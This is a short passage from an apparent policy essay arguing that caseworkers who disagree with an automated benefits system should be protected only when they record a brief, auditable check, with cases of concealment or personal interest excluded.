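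Protecting caseworkers who disagree with the system also carries a risk, because some benefit fraud involves agency employees. The protection should therefore cover honest decisions based on a check that the worker has recorded, and exclude cases where the worker concealed something or had a personal interest in the claim. The record could be as short as "employer confirmed two pay packets in March". An auditor could verify that with one phone call, and the worker would not have to write a long explanation of why she disagreed with the system.
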